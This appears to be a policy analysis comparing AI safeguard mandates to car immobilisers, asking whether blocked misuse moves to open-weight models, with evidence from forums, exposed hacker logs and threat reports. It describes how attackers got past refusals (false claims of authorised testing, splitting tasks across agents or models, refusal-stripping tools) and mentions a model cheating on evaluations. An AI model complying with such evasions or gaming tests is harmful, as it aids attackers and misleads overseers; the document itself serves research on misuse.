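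Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai added systems to GLM-5.3 that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Fasano and colleagues still got round its safeguards with simple techniques in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. None of those techniques worked on protected Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion fits what AISI, CAISI and SaferAI found for the previous model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model privately can also remove the safeguards built into its weights.

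### Price, hardware and skill

Open-weight models are cheaper to use. On exercises that both models solved every time, AISI calculated a cost of $6.12 per exercise for GLM-5.2 and $15.17 for Opus 4.6. V4-Pro cost $0.28, against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. (These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI used other providers for the open-weight models, so its own costs may have differed.)

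For a single attack the saving hardly matters, since few criminals would give up over $85, and some pay nothing because they use stolen accounts. It matters more for attacks that need many tries. One exercise with Opus 4.5 costs as much as 44 with V4-Pro. If a model succeeds 5 per cent of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 44 is 1 − 0.95⁴⁴, or about 90 per cent. Low prices can therefore make up for low ability, but only if the model can sometimes complete every step and failed attempts carry no penalty, such as alerting the target.

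The low advertised prices for open-weight models are for hosted services, where the company running the model could in principle monitor requests and close accounts. To avoid this, a misuser would have to run the weights on hardware they own or rent.

The largest models need a lot of memory. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base with 700 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. CAISI ran a compressed version that uses one byte per parameter, so the weights alone take up about 700 gigabytes. A top gaming graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes. Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, would need four times as much memory as GLM-5.2 at the same compression. CAISI used cloud servers with specialised chips, and a criminal with money could rent similar ones.

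Someone who will not rent hardware can wait for a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from a year earlier or less. That may not hold after the capability jumps of 2026. If it does, the hardware barrier lengthens the lag behind the frontier from a few months to up to a year.

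Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the computing power and expertise needed to run and retrain the largest models concentrate the risk among well-resourced actors. This argument is plausible for now, though Z.ai, which helped write the framework, benefits from it. The framework also contains the main objection, which is that once one person has produced a version without safeguards, others can pass it on to many users who don't need the skill to make it.

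That is more convenient for the user than what happened in Winnipeg, where experienced thieves taught their friends to defeat immobilisers but the friends still had to learn the method. Someone who downloads a ready-made version only has to learn how to run it, and they don't even need to learn that if another person offers it as a service. The main obstacles are then money and hardware, which only the operator has to deal with.

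### Reliability

A model can appear to have done a job that it hasn't, whereas a thief can tell whether an old car has started. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by Irregular in which GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. A model that cheats may earn a test score that overstates its skill, and an attacker who cannot check its work may act on a false report of success.

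A model's unreliability protects people less when users can discover its mistakes quickly. A hacker can immediately test code that breaks into a program on a copy of that program, so a failure wastes a few minutes and a little computing. A mistake in a laboratory procedure may take weeks to show, and a novice may never work out which step was wrong. Unreliability is therefore probably a bigger obstacle in biology than in hacking, even where two models' test scores are close.

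### Adequate-model and frontier-dependent misuse

The value of a hosted model to a misuser is the extra success it brings over the best unprotected alternative. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, define this as misuse uplift. In simplified form:

uplift = success rate with the protected model − success rate with the weaker, unprotected one

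A blocked user loses little by switching to an open-weight model if the uplift is close to zero, since any adequate model will do, but will often fail after switching if the uplift is large, because the misuse then needs a frontier model.

Many of the tasks that researchers use to test safeguards fall in the adequate group. Brown and colleagues found that most models, including relatively weak ones, scored above 80 per cent on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of one standard test set. They had to write harder questions to measure uplift, and kept only 50 biology questions from 4,800 candidates. This fraction does not measure the share of misuse that needs a strong model, because they also discarded questions that strong models disagreed about or that well-protected models were willing to answer. But the results suggest that blocking a typical harmful test question withholds little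 that a misuser could not get elsewhere.

The misuse that an adequate model can support can be serious. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the corrected code becomes public before users receive the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 such fixes and had it work backwards to the flaws. The model built working attacks on six Firefox releases, each triggered by a single click, for about $1,000 per attack. This was a controlled test, but Firefox has over 200 million users (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). FAR.AI put the cost of a random search for a universal jailbreak against Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol at more than $14,000. A universal jailbreak is not the same thing as a browser attack, but someone who only wanted to attack Firefox this way would have little reason to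 pay for one.

Breaking into a well-defended network without human help is the best current example of misuse that depends on a frontier model. Evidence from Zero Energy suggests that even a model as good as GPT-5.6 Sol is not capable enough. If safeguards keep an attacker from using GPT-6.2 Astra for this, an attacker who switches to a weaker model would probably fail, have to do much of the work by hand, or have to choose an easier victim.

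The boundary between the two groups moves over time. This has no real parallel among cars, since a joyride needed no better a car in 2010 than in 1995. Building a complete exploit required a frontier model in April 2026 but no longer did by September. A mandate therefore delays this kind of misuse by about as long as the capability lag. The delay is worth having if defenders use it. Anthropic initially restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations, which used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software, according to Fasano and colleagues. An attacker who gets a similar model five months later can't exploit a flaw once its fix has reached users.

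Biology is harder to place in either group, but by August 2025 an open-weight model was already a close substitute for a hosted one on knowledge alone. That month, OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on the practical knowledge and troubleshooting that dangerous biological work requires. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) recounts that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best hosted model. Other leading open-weight models did about as well, and the best open-weight and hosted models came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts.

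A biological attack requires more than written answers, however. Zhang also lists organisation, infrastructure, money and time among the things that distinguish one attacker from another, and a better model supplies few of these. The comparison is also more than a year old, and hosted models may since have improved more at guiding a novice through laboratory work than at answering questions. Without a test of how well current models give such guidance, nobody can say how much a would-be attacker loses by switching to an open-weight model.

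Everyday misuse should shift to open-weight models most easily, because it does not need the most capable model. But little of it may shift, since hosted safeguards block everyday hacking less reliably than requests about biological weapons. Would-be biological attackers have more reason to switch, but switching helps them only if they can run a large model and act on its answers.

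## Why unprotected models do not wear out and cannot be counted

An immobiliser mandate on new cars becomes more effective every year because owners scrap the unprotected cars that thieves could steal instead. Researchers can also track this change through a vehicle register. A mandate on frontier models would have neither advantage. People can keep and copy open-weight models indefinitely, developers keep publishing better ones, and nobody knows how many copies exist or what people do with them.

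### How the stock of unprotected cars shrinks

Once every new car has an immobiliser, the number of unprotected cars depends only on how many survive from one year to the next:

U(t+1) = s × U(t)

Here U(t) is the number of unprotected cars in year t, and s is the share of them still on the road a year later.

Two Dutch figures give a rough value for s. Morgan and colleagues estimate that half of Dutch vehicles had an immobiliser by 2000, and van Ours and Vollaard put the share at almost 90 per cent of cars in 2010. If the fleet stayed the same size, the number of unprotected cars fell to about a fifth in ten years, so s was about 0.85 (0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.20). At that rate, fewer than 2 per cent of the unprotected cars remain after 25 years, which is consistent with van Ours and Vollaard's figure of about 25 years for replacing nearly the whole fleet.

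A constant s is a simplification, since owners scrap few three-year-old cars and many 15-year-old ones.

### Why the stock of open-weight models grows

The counterpart for models has an extra term:

M(t+1) = s × M(t) + n(t)

M(t) is the number of different open-weight models a misuser could obtain in year t, and n(t) is the number people add that year. The equation counts models, not copies, because one copy can supply any number of users.

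For models, s is close to one because a model disappears only when everyone who holds a copy has lost or deleted it. If k people hold copies and each has an independent chance q of losing theirs within a year, the model survives the year with probability 1 − q^k. Even if q is 0.5, the chance of survival is 97 per cent with five holders and 99.9 per cent with ten.

The table starts with 100 unprotected cars and 100 open-weight models. It uses an s of 0.85 for cars and 0.99 for models, and the last column adds 20 new models a year. The figures for models are invented to illustrate how the totals change over time.

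| Years after the mandate | Unprotected cars | Models, if nobody publishes more | Models, with 20 new ones a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 44 | 95 | 193 |
| 10 | 20 | 90 | 282 |
| 25 | 2 | 78 | 522 |

Most of the models already in circulation would therefore remain even if all new releases stopped. If releases continue, the stock of models rises towards n/(1 − s), or 2,000 in this example, while the stock of unprotected cars falls towards zero.

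New unprotected models come both from developers and from people who strip the safeguards out of existing models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a study of models on the sharing platform Hugging Face, counted about 89 new "uncensored" models per month before November 2025. Then a program called Heretic let people remove a model's refusals with a single command, and the rate rose to about 338 per month. Many of these are versions of the same few base models, so they add much less variety than the same number of unrelated models would.

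A misuser needs only one model that is good enough, so the best one available matters more than the count. If B(t) is the ability of the best open-weight model in year t, and b(t+1) that of the best newcomer, then:

B(t+1) = the larger of B(t) and b(t+1)

B cannot fall as long as one copy of the best model survives. A worldwide halt to open-weight releases would keep B at its current level while hosted models continued to improve. Misuse that needs a frontier model would then become harder to shift to open-weight models, but misuse for which today's open-weight models are adequate would be as easy as before.

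### How permanent a release is in practice

Attempts to withdraw models have mostly moved them to other sites. In May 2025 the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image generators designed to depict real people, which some users had used to make nonconsensual pornography. Users organised an archive, and more than 5,000 of the banned models reappeared on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

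Hugging Face removes some models too. In October 2026 it took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its creator had stripped of refusals and marketed for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that a similar version by the same creator stayed up. 10a Labs found that people had repackaged each uncensored original 2.4 times on average, usually in compressed form under a different account, so deleting the original seldom removes the model.

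The copies are less independent than the survival formula assumes. Three accounts had published 52 per cent of the 8,164 repackaged versions, and one of them, which had published 936, has since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs states that copies of that account's models persist elsewhere, but does not say how many.

Some enthusiasts are preparing for larger removals by using BitTorrent, which lets users send pieces of a file directly to one another without a central site having to store it. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* advertises links that nobody can take down. *LibreAGI* (2026) describes a members-only archive based on the less confident premise that a model can disappear if its uploader deletes it and nobody else has kept the files. The archive gives members four times the usual credit for sharing a model when only one copy is left.

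On 30 November 2026 that archive listed 33 items, 23 of them models with their refusals removed. All the original repositories were still on Hugging Face the next day, so the archive had not yet had to replace anything. Its catalogue came to about 936 gigabytes, only a third more than the 700 gigabytes that GLM-5.2 alone needs in compressed form. Volunteers can easily preserve small models. The largest models, which are the most useful for serious hacking, need more storage, so fewer people will probably keep copies, although a handful of people is enough to preserve them.

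Publishing weights is therefore close to irreversible. If a developer learns that a model it has released has a dangerous ability, it can publish a safer version, but people who prefer the first version will keep it. A developer that withholds its weights can still release them later. Hyundai and Kia could offer a fix for cars that had been on the road for years, and owners had a reason to accept it because it protected their own property, but people who misuse a model have no such reason to update it.

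Protection built into the weights is much less durable than the weights. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous subjects, but the *International AI Safety Report* notes that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning.

### Whether old models lose their value

The danger an open-weight model poses can change over time even though its weights stay the same, because the world around it changes. How much the danger changes depends on whether the victims can adapt.

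Defenders can make an old model less useful for hacking by fixing the flaws that attackers exploit. A model that could break into much of the software of 2026 should be able to break into less of the software of 2030. The decline may be gradual, because many organisations are slow to update and an attacker can give an old model information about newly discovered flaws.

Other victims cannot protect themselves with anything like a software update. The chemistry of an explosive does not change, and someone who wants to make a sexual image of a classmate needs only a photograph and a good enough generator, which will remain good enough after better ones appear. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

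An old model can even become more useful, whereas an old car becomes harder to keep on the road. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied hackers whom Anthropic had banned. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, they expect the most dangerous attackers to stand out by the software they build around a model to link the stages of an attack. That software can improve while the weights stay the same. Hardware also improves, so an old model tends to become cheaper to run.

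For now, hardware limits many users to small models. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a scan of privately run models reachable over the internet, found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters. Four-bit compression, which uses half a byte per parameter, accounted for 72 per cent of the compression formats observed. At that compression, an 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 4 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary gaming computer, while GLM-5.2 would take up about 350 gigabytes.

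The same scan suggests that people are slow to replace an adequate model. Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the three most common model families whether SentinelLABS counted machines, days or individual sightings. Most of their users are presumably harmless, so this is only indirect evidence about misusers.

The claim that model weights never become less useful for misuse as they age is therefore roughly right where victims cannot adapt, but too strong for hacking. Even for hacking, new releases more than make up for the declining usefulness of older models.

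### What the vehicle register supplied

A growing stock of substitutes does not prove that anyone switches to them. To measure switching among car thieves, van Ours and Vollaard needed four kinds of information, and only some of it has a counterpart for open-weight models:

| What the Dutch estimate needed | Where it came from | Closest counterpart for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Cars at risk of theft, by model | Counts of registered cars | Download counts |
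| Year of manufacture | Year of first registration | Publication date, usually public |
| Whether a car had an immobiliser | The insurer Allianz's list of dates | Descriptions that uploaders choose |
| Every reported theft, matched to a model | The vehicle authority's theft records | None |

Even this register lacked the month of first registration, so van Ours and Vollaard could not tell how long a new car had been exposed to theft and therefore left out cars in their first year.

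The last row shows the most serious gap for AI, and a register of copies would not fill it. Thefts per 1,000 cars is informative because a thief can take each car only once at a time. Harmful acts per 1,000 copies would be of little use to a government, since one copy can serve a single hobbyist or a criminal service with thousands of customers. Yearly totals of harmful acts for each model, from before and after a mandate, would be enough to look for displacement, but nobody has them because victims rarely learn whether an attacker used a model, or which one.

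Researchers have to rely on partial substitutes, most of which measure the supply of models instead of their misuse.

### Download counts

Downloads are the standard measure of open-weight model adoption, and *The ATOM Report* (2026) uses the running total on Hugging Face as its main indicator. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) counted downloads of models whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had removed or weakened their safeguards. By 9 September 2025, there were 8,608 repositories of such models (pages of files, usually for one model each), with 43.1 million downloads in total.

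The total of 43.1 million downloads is not much higher than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model of modest size, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of people behind the 43.1 million is unknown. Someone who starts a fresh cloud server every day and fetches the same model each time adds 365 downloads in a year, while someone who downloads it once and passes it to 100 friends adds one. Sokhansanj also found no download figures for 837 of the repositories, and the count leaves out other sharing sites.

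Repeated downloads inflate the estimated number of users, while private sharing and missing figures reduce it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) used Hugging Face's internal records, which remove duplicates and are more precise than the public totals, but more precise counts still would not show what people did with the files.

### Counts of modified models

Studies of modified models come closer to the unprotected stock, but their totals depend heavily on what they include:

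| Source | What it counted | Date | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | Repositories found by safety-related keywords | September 2025 | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | Uncensored originals | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| 10a Labs | Originals, repackaged copies, merged models and datasets | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 |
| Stokel-Walker | Models with labels such as "uncensored" | July 2026 | over 6,500 |

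*Learning From the Best* (2026) found 2,669,509 public model repositories on Hugging Face in February 2026. The largest figure is less than half of one per cent of that total. This share does not show how great the danger is, because a single capable model can be enough to cause harm.

The number of unprotected models is growing steeply by any definition. WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reported that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models, whose weights have been edited to suppress refusals, up from about 600 in 2024.

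Keyword searches include some models they shouldn't and miss others. Sokhansanj's list of terms included "roleplay", which must have brought in some models made for harmless fiction. When he tested 20 of the modified models, they complied with 80.0 per cent of unsafe requests, against 19.2 per cent for unmodified ones, so the labels are informative but imperfect. 10a Labs used an AI model to sort its search results and did not check how often the model was wrong. Neither study could count models that their owners had modified and kept private, as a careful criminal would. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, calls finding such models at scale the biggest barrier to research on them.

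10a Labs also searched the code-sharing site GitHub and found 1,643 applications built to work with uncensored models. It classified 411 of them as openly malicious, for example tools for writing malware. These applications are better evidence of intent than model uploads, but they don't show that anyone carried out an attack, and criminals have little reason to publish their code.

A rise in any of these numbers after a mandate would be hard to interpret. New uncensored models multiplied in November 2025 because a tool had made them easy to produce. The number of applications began to grow in mid-2025, as Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer, matured. An analyst who knew only that safeguards on hosted models had tightened in the same months could easily have mistaken both increases for displacement.

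### Scans for exposed models

A scan can detect models that are running. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys searched for computers opened this way over 293 days and found 175,108 in 130 countries.

Few of the machines were online at the same time. Of the total, 36 per cent were seen exactly once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the sightings. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reported 10,600 exposed machines in September 2025, of which 1,500 answered at least one of two test questions. The larger figure is a total over most of a year, and it may include some home computers more than once because their internet addresses change.

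Signs of misuse were scarce, and their number depended on the definition. SentinelLABS identified 201 machines, about 0.1 per cent of the total, whose standing instructions contained a standard text telling the model to ignore its safeguards. It called this a lower bound. Vicens's Reuters report on the same scan, *Open-source AI models vulnerable to criminal misuse, researchers warn*, gives a broader measure. The researchers could read the standing instructions of roughly a quarter of the models, and judged that 7.5 per cent of those could enable harm. If none of the rest could, the share for all models would be about 1.9 per cent.

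The scan probably underestimates misuse. It misses anyone who keeps Ollama's default setting, uses different software or puts the machine behind a firewall, so it is better at finding careless users than malicious ones. The owner of an exposed machine may also be a victim, since strangers can send it their own requests, using electricity the owner pays for.

### What a provider can see

The most detailed records of misuse come from the companies that run hosted models. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matched 13,873 observed actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques. They knew what each account holder had asked for and roughly how skilled that person was. The Dutch study had less information than this about any car thief.

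Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts from a larger number of bans because their records were detailed enough to analyse, so the sample probably over-represents long or elaborate operations. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from about 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues think this reflects a real shift towards more dangerous work, but acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. Provider records can therefore show a rise in misuse when the provider has only become better at finding it.

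For displacement the more important error runs the other way. Suppose 100 people misuse a hosted model and the provider detects half of them, so that it reports 50 cases. It then tightens its safeguards, and the next year it reports only 20. At least three different changes would produce that result (leaving aside the effect of the bans themselves):

| What the misusers did | Left on the hosted model | Share detected | Cases reported | Misusers on any model |
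|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 gave up | 40 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 60 moved to open-weight models | 40 | 50% | 20 | 100 |
| All stayed and hid their purpose better | 100 | 20% | 20 | 100 |

The provider's records are identical in all three scenarios, so a report of 20 cases would look like success each time, even though total misuse has fallen only in the first. When a Dutch thief gave up on new Escorts and took an old one, that theft entered the same register. Anthropic's records are more like a theft register that omits every car without an immobiliser. At best, such records can measure a safeguard's gross effect, and they count every misuser who leaves as one the safeguard stopped.

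The people who leave are unlikely to be typical, either. In *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026), the law firm Mishcon de Reya cautions that more sophisticated attackers may choose open-weight models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so the data probably understate what the most capable ones do. The inference is reasonable, but the firm does not count such attackers.

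Anthropic's most recent figures have the same possible explanations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that only one of these, a case of distillation (using a model's answers to train another), involved Fable or Mythos, the company's most capable and best-protected models. The safeguards may have stopped would-be misusers, sent them to weaker models or other companies, or failed to detect them. Fable and Mythos were also available for only part of the period, and Mythos only to selected organisations at first, so people had less opportunity to misuse them.

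## Whether misuse has moved to open-weight models

A provider can't see what people do after they leave its service, so evidence of switching has to come from elsewhere. Most of it concerns hacking and comes from hackers' posts on criminal forums and files they accidentally left exposed online. Some hackers have turned to unrestricted models because a hosted one refused to help. Many others have stayed with hosted models, often because they could get around refusals through prompting.

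An attack with an open-weight model counts as displacement only if the attacker chose that model because of a safeguard on another one. An attacker who chose it because it was cheap or ran on a private computer would have used it even if hosted models had no safeguards. Few sources distinguish attackers with these motives from those avoiding safeguards.

### What hackers write on forums

Two security companies published seemingly conflicting findings about criminal forums on 23 June 2026. ReliaQuest (2026) reported that criminals' preference had shifted to uncensored open-weight models such as Qwen, Dolphin and Mistral. One forum user called GPT models "unusable for a long time now". Another wrote that even the smartest model was useless to them without a way past its restrictions. Forum users accept that open-weight models are less capable, but consider them more predictable because no provider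 can cut off the work halfway.

ReliaQuest makes the most direct claim of displacement of any threat report, because it names safeguards as the cause. But its announcement gives no number of posts or users, and no earlier figure for comparison. Talos, the threat-research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, reported in *Cybercriminal abuse of large language models* that some criminals were already using uncensored models in 2025 while others jailbroke ordinary ones. ReliaQuest would need to show that the use of uncensored models had grown at the expense of jailbreaking, which a handful of quotations can't do.

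For *Dark AI* (2026), the Russian company BI.ZONE examined more than 7,400 posts about AI on underground sites. Over 77 per cent were about getting round the restrictions of public models, 22 per cent were about uncensored models, and about 1 per cent were about using AI throughout an attack. About 70 per cent of the uncensored models on offer were retrained open-source models, and the rest were public models with a jailbreak built in. If the posts about uncensored models were split in the same proportions, about 15 per cent of all posts concerned retrained open-source models, or one for every five about getting round the restrictions of public models.

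These shares do not measure what hackers use. A jailbreak for a hosted model stops working once the provider fixes the weakness, so people keep asking for new ones, whereas someone with a working downloaded model has little reason to ask for another. BI.ZONE's "public models" also include at least one open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither kind of model worked well for beginners, because code from jailbroken public models usually contained errors and none of the popular uncensored models that BI.ZONE tested could produce a ready-to-use tool.

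Both companies may be right. Restrictions frustrate the people in both sets of posts. Some have given up on hosted models, but more, by BI.ZONE's count, are still trying to bypass the safeguards.

*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, by the academics Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), covers a longer period than the other studies of the forums. It draws on a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The team selected 97,895 AI-related threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and December 2025. Two researchers analysed about 3,200 of these in detail. The team then extended the collection to July 2026 and analysed a further sample of 575 threads.

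In the first two years, forum users had some success with jailbreaks for the main chatbots. From late 2024 they complained that new ones were hard to find and worked for a week at most. Discussion then turned to jailbreaks for open-source models that people run offline. These keep working because nobody updates the model, but users found that the models were slower, far less capable and needed powerful hardware.

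Safeguards improved and some users then turned to a worse tool, which is the order of events one would expect from displacement. But Hughes and colleagues do not count how many users did so. They charted the number of threads that mentioned ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other hosted products, as well as a jailbroken model called WormGPT, which always appeared in fewer than 25 threads at a time. They did not chart Qwen, Llama or DeepSeek, so the charts cannot show whether discussion of open-weight models grew as jailbreaks became scarce.

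Most of the adoption they found was of mainstream products. Interest in "Dark AI", their term for chatbots sold specifically for crime, declined after early 2024. People who said they had developed one such product withdrew it, admitting that it amounted to nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT and that they thought a jailbroken ChatGPT would do as well or better. The product ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model.

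From January 2026, forum users took up Claude in large numbers, mostly for the ordinary programming that a criminal business needs. Their jailbreaks also became more elaborate. One post from that spring describes starting a reply in a less restrictive hosted model and then switching to Claude to continue it. This is tactical displacement, because the user turned to the less restrictive model to get round Claude's safeguards rather than to replace Claude.

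Hughes and colleagues conclude that safeguards add enough friction to hold back large-scale misuse by beginners. They describe their paper as critical of the technology and call this conclusion possibly counterintuitive, so it is more credible than the same claim from an AI company. They acknowledge that open forums show little of what happens in private groups, and a hacker with a profitable method has good reason not to post about it.

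Their findings also suggest a substitute other than open-weight models. Beginners got little use out of AI coding tools, even when the tools complied with their requests, and found ready-made attack scripts more useful. A beginner whom a chatbot refuses may go back to those scripts. Counting the AI models used for misuse would not detect this displacement, and where it happens, the refusal prevents less harm than it appears to.

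### What hackers leave on their servers

The clearest single case of a switch comes from prompt logs and other files that hackers had left exposed, which Cisco Talos analysed in August 2026. A Spanish-speaking hacker had set up an AI agent to find weaknesses in Telegram Mini Apps, small programs that run inside the messaging service. The first model refused, and after a long time trying to persuade it, the hacker moved to an uncensored model, which did the work quickly. At least once, the agent copied an app's database, including data on more than 1,300 users and several hundred cryptocurrency wallet records, and prepared a withdrawal.

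The safeguard held, but it only delayed the hacker. Talos does not name either model in its account of the case, so the uncensored one could have been an open-weight model on the hacker's own machine or a service that someone else ran.

Most of the hackers in the logs did not need to switch to open-weight models. They could often get help by claiming that they owned the target or that the task was part of a hacking competition. Others split the work so that no single request looked dangerous. A toolkit called Hephaestus divided its attacks among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, and Talos found almost no sign that any model had objected. Another hacker, who seemed to control nearly 2,000 Android televisions, got a model to build software for flooding websites with traffic. The model began to object only after the basic tool existed.

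Hackers probably depend on hosted models less than these logs suggest. Talos collected the logs largely from computers running programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which connect to hosted models and keep a record of the user's prompts. A hacker who used only a local model would rarely appear in them. The logs are good evidence that hosted models often help hackers, but they are not a basis for estimating what share of hackers use such models.

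The security company CrowdStrike found servers that four hacking groups had left open to the internet, and used the contents to identify which models the groups had used between May and August 2026. The groups had mostly used versions of Claude, along with some DeepSeek models, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), a summary of WIRED's report on the research. One group, which targeted health care in Argentina, compromised at least 15 organisations with two Claude models and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Four careless groups are a small sample, but this method could have detected a wholesale move to open-weight models and found none.

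All four groups got past the safeguards, often by presenting the work as authorised security testing. They also combined models to exploit differences in their safeguards. This displaces single tasks rather than whole attackers. A hacker can send DeepSeek the step that Claude refuses and return to Claude for the next one. Anthropic would still see that hacker as a customer but would have no record of the step sent to DeepSeek.

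Some misuse may also be shifting to older models from the same company. CrowdStrike found that the groups almost always used older versions, and its senior vice president Adam Meyers told WIRED that protections differ "even from one company". Misusers could then turn to older hosted models, as thieves could turn to older cars without immobilisers. But Meyers added that legitimate users often choose older models too, because they cost less.

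Price could equally explain the use of DeepSeek. Geller (2026), in *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions*, reports that the two groups with simple software still broke into numerous organisations. CrowdStrike concluded, according to the same article, that the main obstacle to a bigger campaign is the budget for tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. DeepSeek's V4-Pro is far cheaper to run than Claude Opus 4.5, so an attacker with thousands of targets would have reason to use it even if Claude never refused a request.

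The same doubt applies to a larger espionage campaign. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that a China-linked group used DeepSeek and another commercial model with ARTEX, a framework for running many hacking agents at once. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) puts the number of targets at more than 200 organisations and describes extensive intrusions at two Latin American foreign ministries. Neither account suggests that the group had been blocked from using another model, and a Chinese group might well choose a Chinese model anyway. DeepSeek also sells hosted access to its models, so using one does not necessarily mean running it privately.

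Hughes and colleagues found that safeguards hinder misuse, while Talos and CrowdStrike found hackers getting past them with simple excuses. The findings probably differ partly because the studies covered different people. Hughes and colleagues studied forums, which attract many beginners who post about what failed, whereas Talos and CrowdStrike studied logs from people whose operations got far enough to leave files on a server. Talos also found that safeguards hindered less capable users more. When apparent beginners asked for help with attacks and called it bug hunting (finding flaws for a reward), the model often required proof of permission, although repeating the claim was sometimes enough.

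### Stolen and resold access

For a hacker banned by a provider, the closest substitute for a hosted model is the same model on someone else's account. The hacker keeps access to a stronger model than the open-weight alternatives, and the victim pays for the use. Axios reports that some of the hackers in the Talos logs appeared to be using compromised company accounts. CrowdStrike's annual threat-hunting report (2026) describes a campaign in which attackers used stolen access to AI models to send nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes.

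Criminals can also rent access to frontier models. The security company ThreatDown found a network of services that repackage and resell legitimate frontier models (Alger, 2026, *AI Without Guardrails Is Driving a New Era of Cybercrime*). A customer of such a service may believe they have left the big providers while still using one of those providers' models. ThreatDown also counted more than 22 million downloads of openly published "uncensored" models in 30 days. Like other download counts, this is evidence that the models are available, but not that criminals have switched to them.

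In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold model access. Displacement alone would not raise the total number of attacks, so the rise suggests that more people were attacking or that each was attacking more. Some of those who used open models may never have tried a hosted one.

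The evidence on hacking differs in what it can establish and in who stands to gain from it:

| Source | Evidence | Switching or use? | Publisher's interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReliaQuest | Quotations from forum users | Claims a general switch, without counts | Sells automated cyber defence |
| BI.ZONE | 7,400 forum posts | Interest in each route, not use | Sells AI security tools |
| Hughes and colleagues | Forum threads, 2022–2026 | Some switching after late 2024, without counts | Academic, no product |
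| Cisco Talos | Exposed prompt logs | One documented switch, otherwise mostly use of hosted models | Cisco sells security products |
| CrowdStrike's October study | Servers of four groups | Use of both, with some tasks moved to get round safeguards | Sells threat detection |
| ThreatDown | Published models and downloads | Neither, only supply | Sells security software |

All the companies in the table profit when readers worry about AI-assisted attacks. That gives them a reason to exaggerate the danger, but less reason to misstate which models criminals use, since customers will buy much the same protection whether they fear Claude or Qwen. Their disagreement about displacement therefore probably stems more from their methods than from what they sell.

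### Sexual images and the Grok surge

Open-weight models have a larger role in sexual images than in hacking, and are already the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. According to research cited by Hughes and colleagues, abuse communities retrain these models themselves, partly to suit their own purposes and partly to remove restrictions. They use low-rank adaptation, which changes a small set of added numbers instead of the whole model and so works on an ordinary home computer.

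Like professional car thieves, these communities share skills and have a lasting motive, so a safeguard on a hosted service is unlikely to stop them. However, their use of open-weight models does not prove displacement. Many may have started with an open-weight generator because it was private and easy to adapt, without ever trying a hosted one.

The surge of abuse through Grok in early 2026 involved a much less specialised tool. xAI had changed Grok's image generator to make sexualised pictures with very few restrictions, and promoted it on that basis. Users of X, the social network that includes Grok, produced sexualised and violent images of real people without their consent. Some people called for X to be banned entirely.

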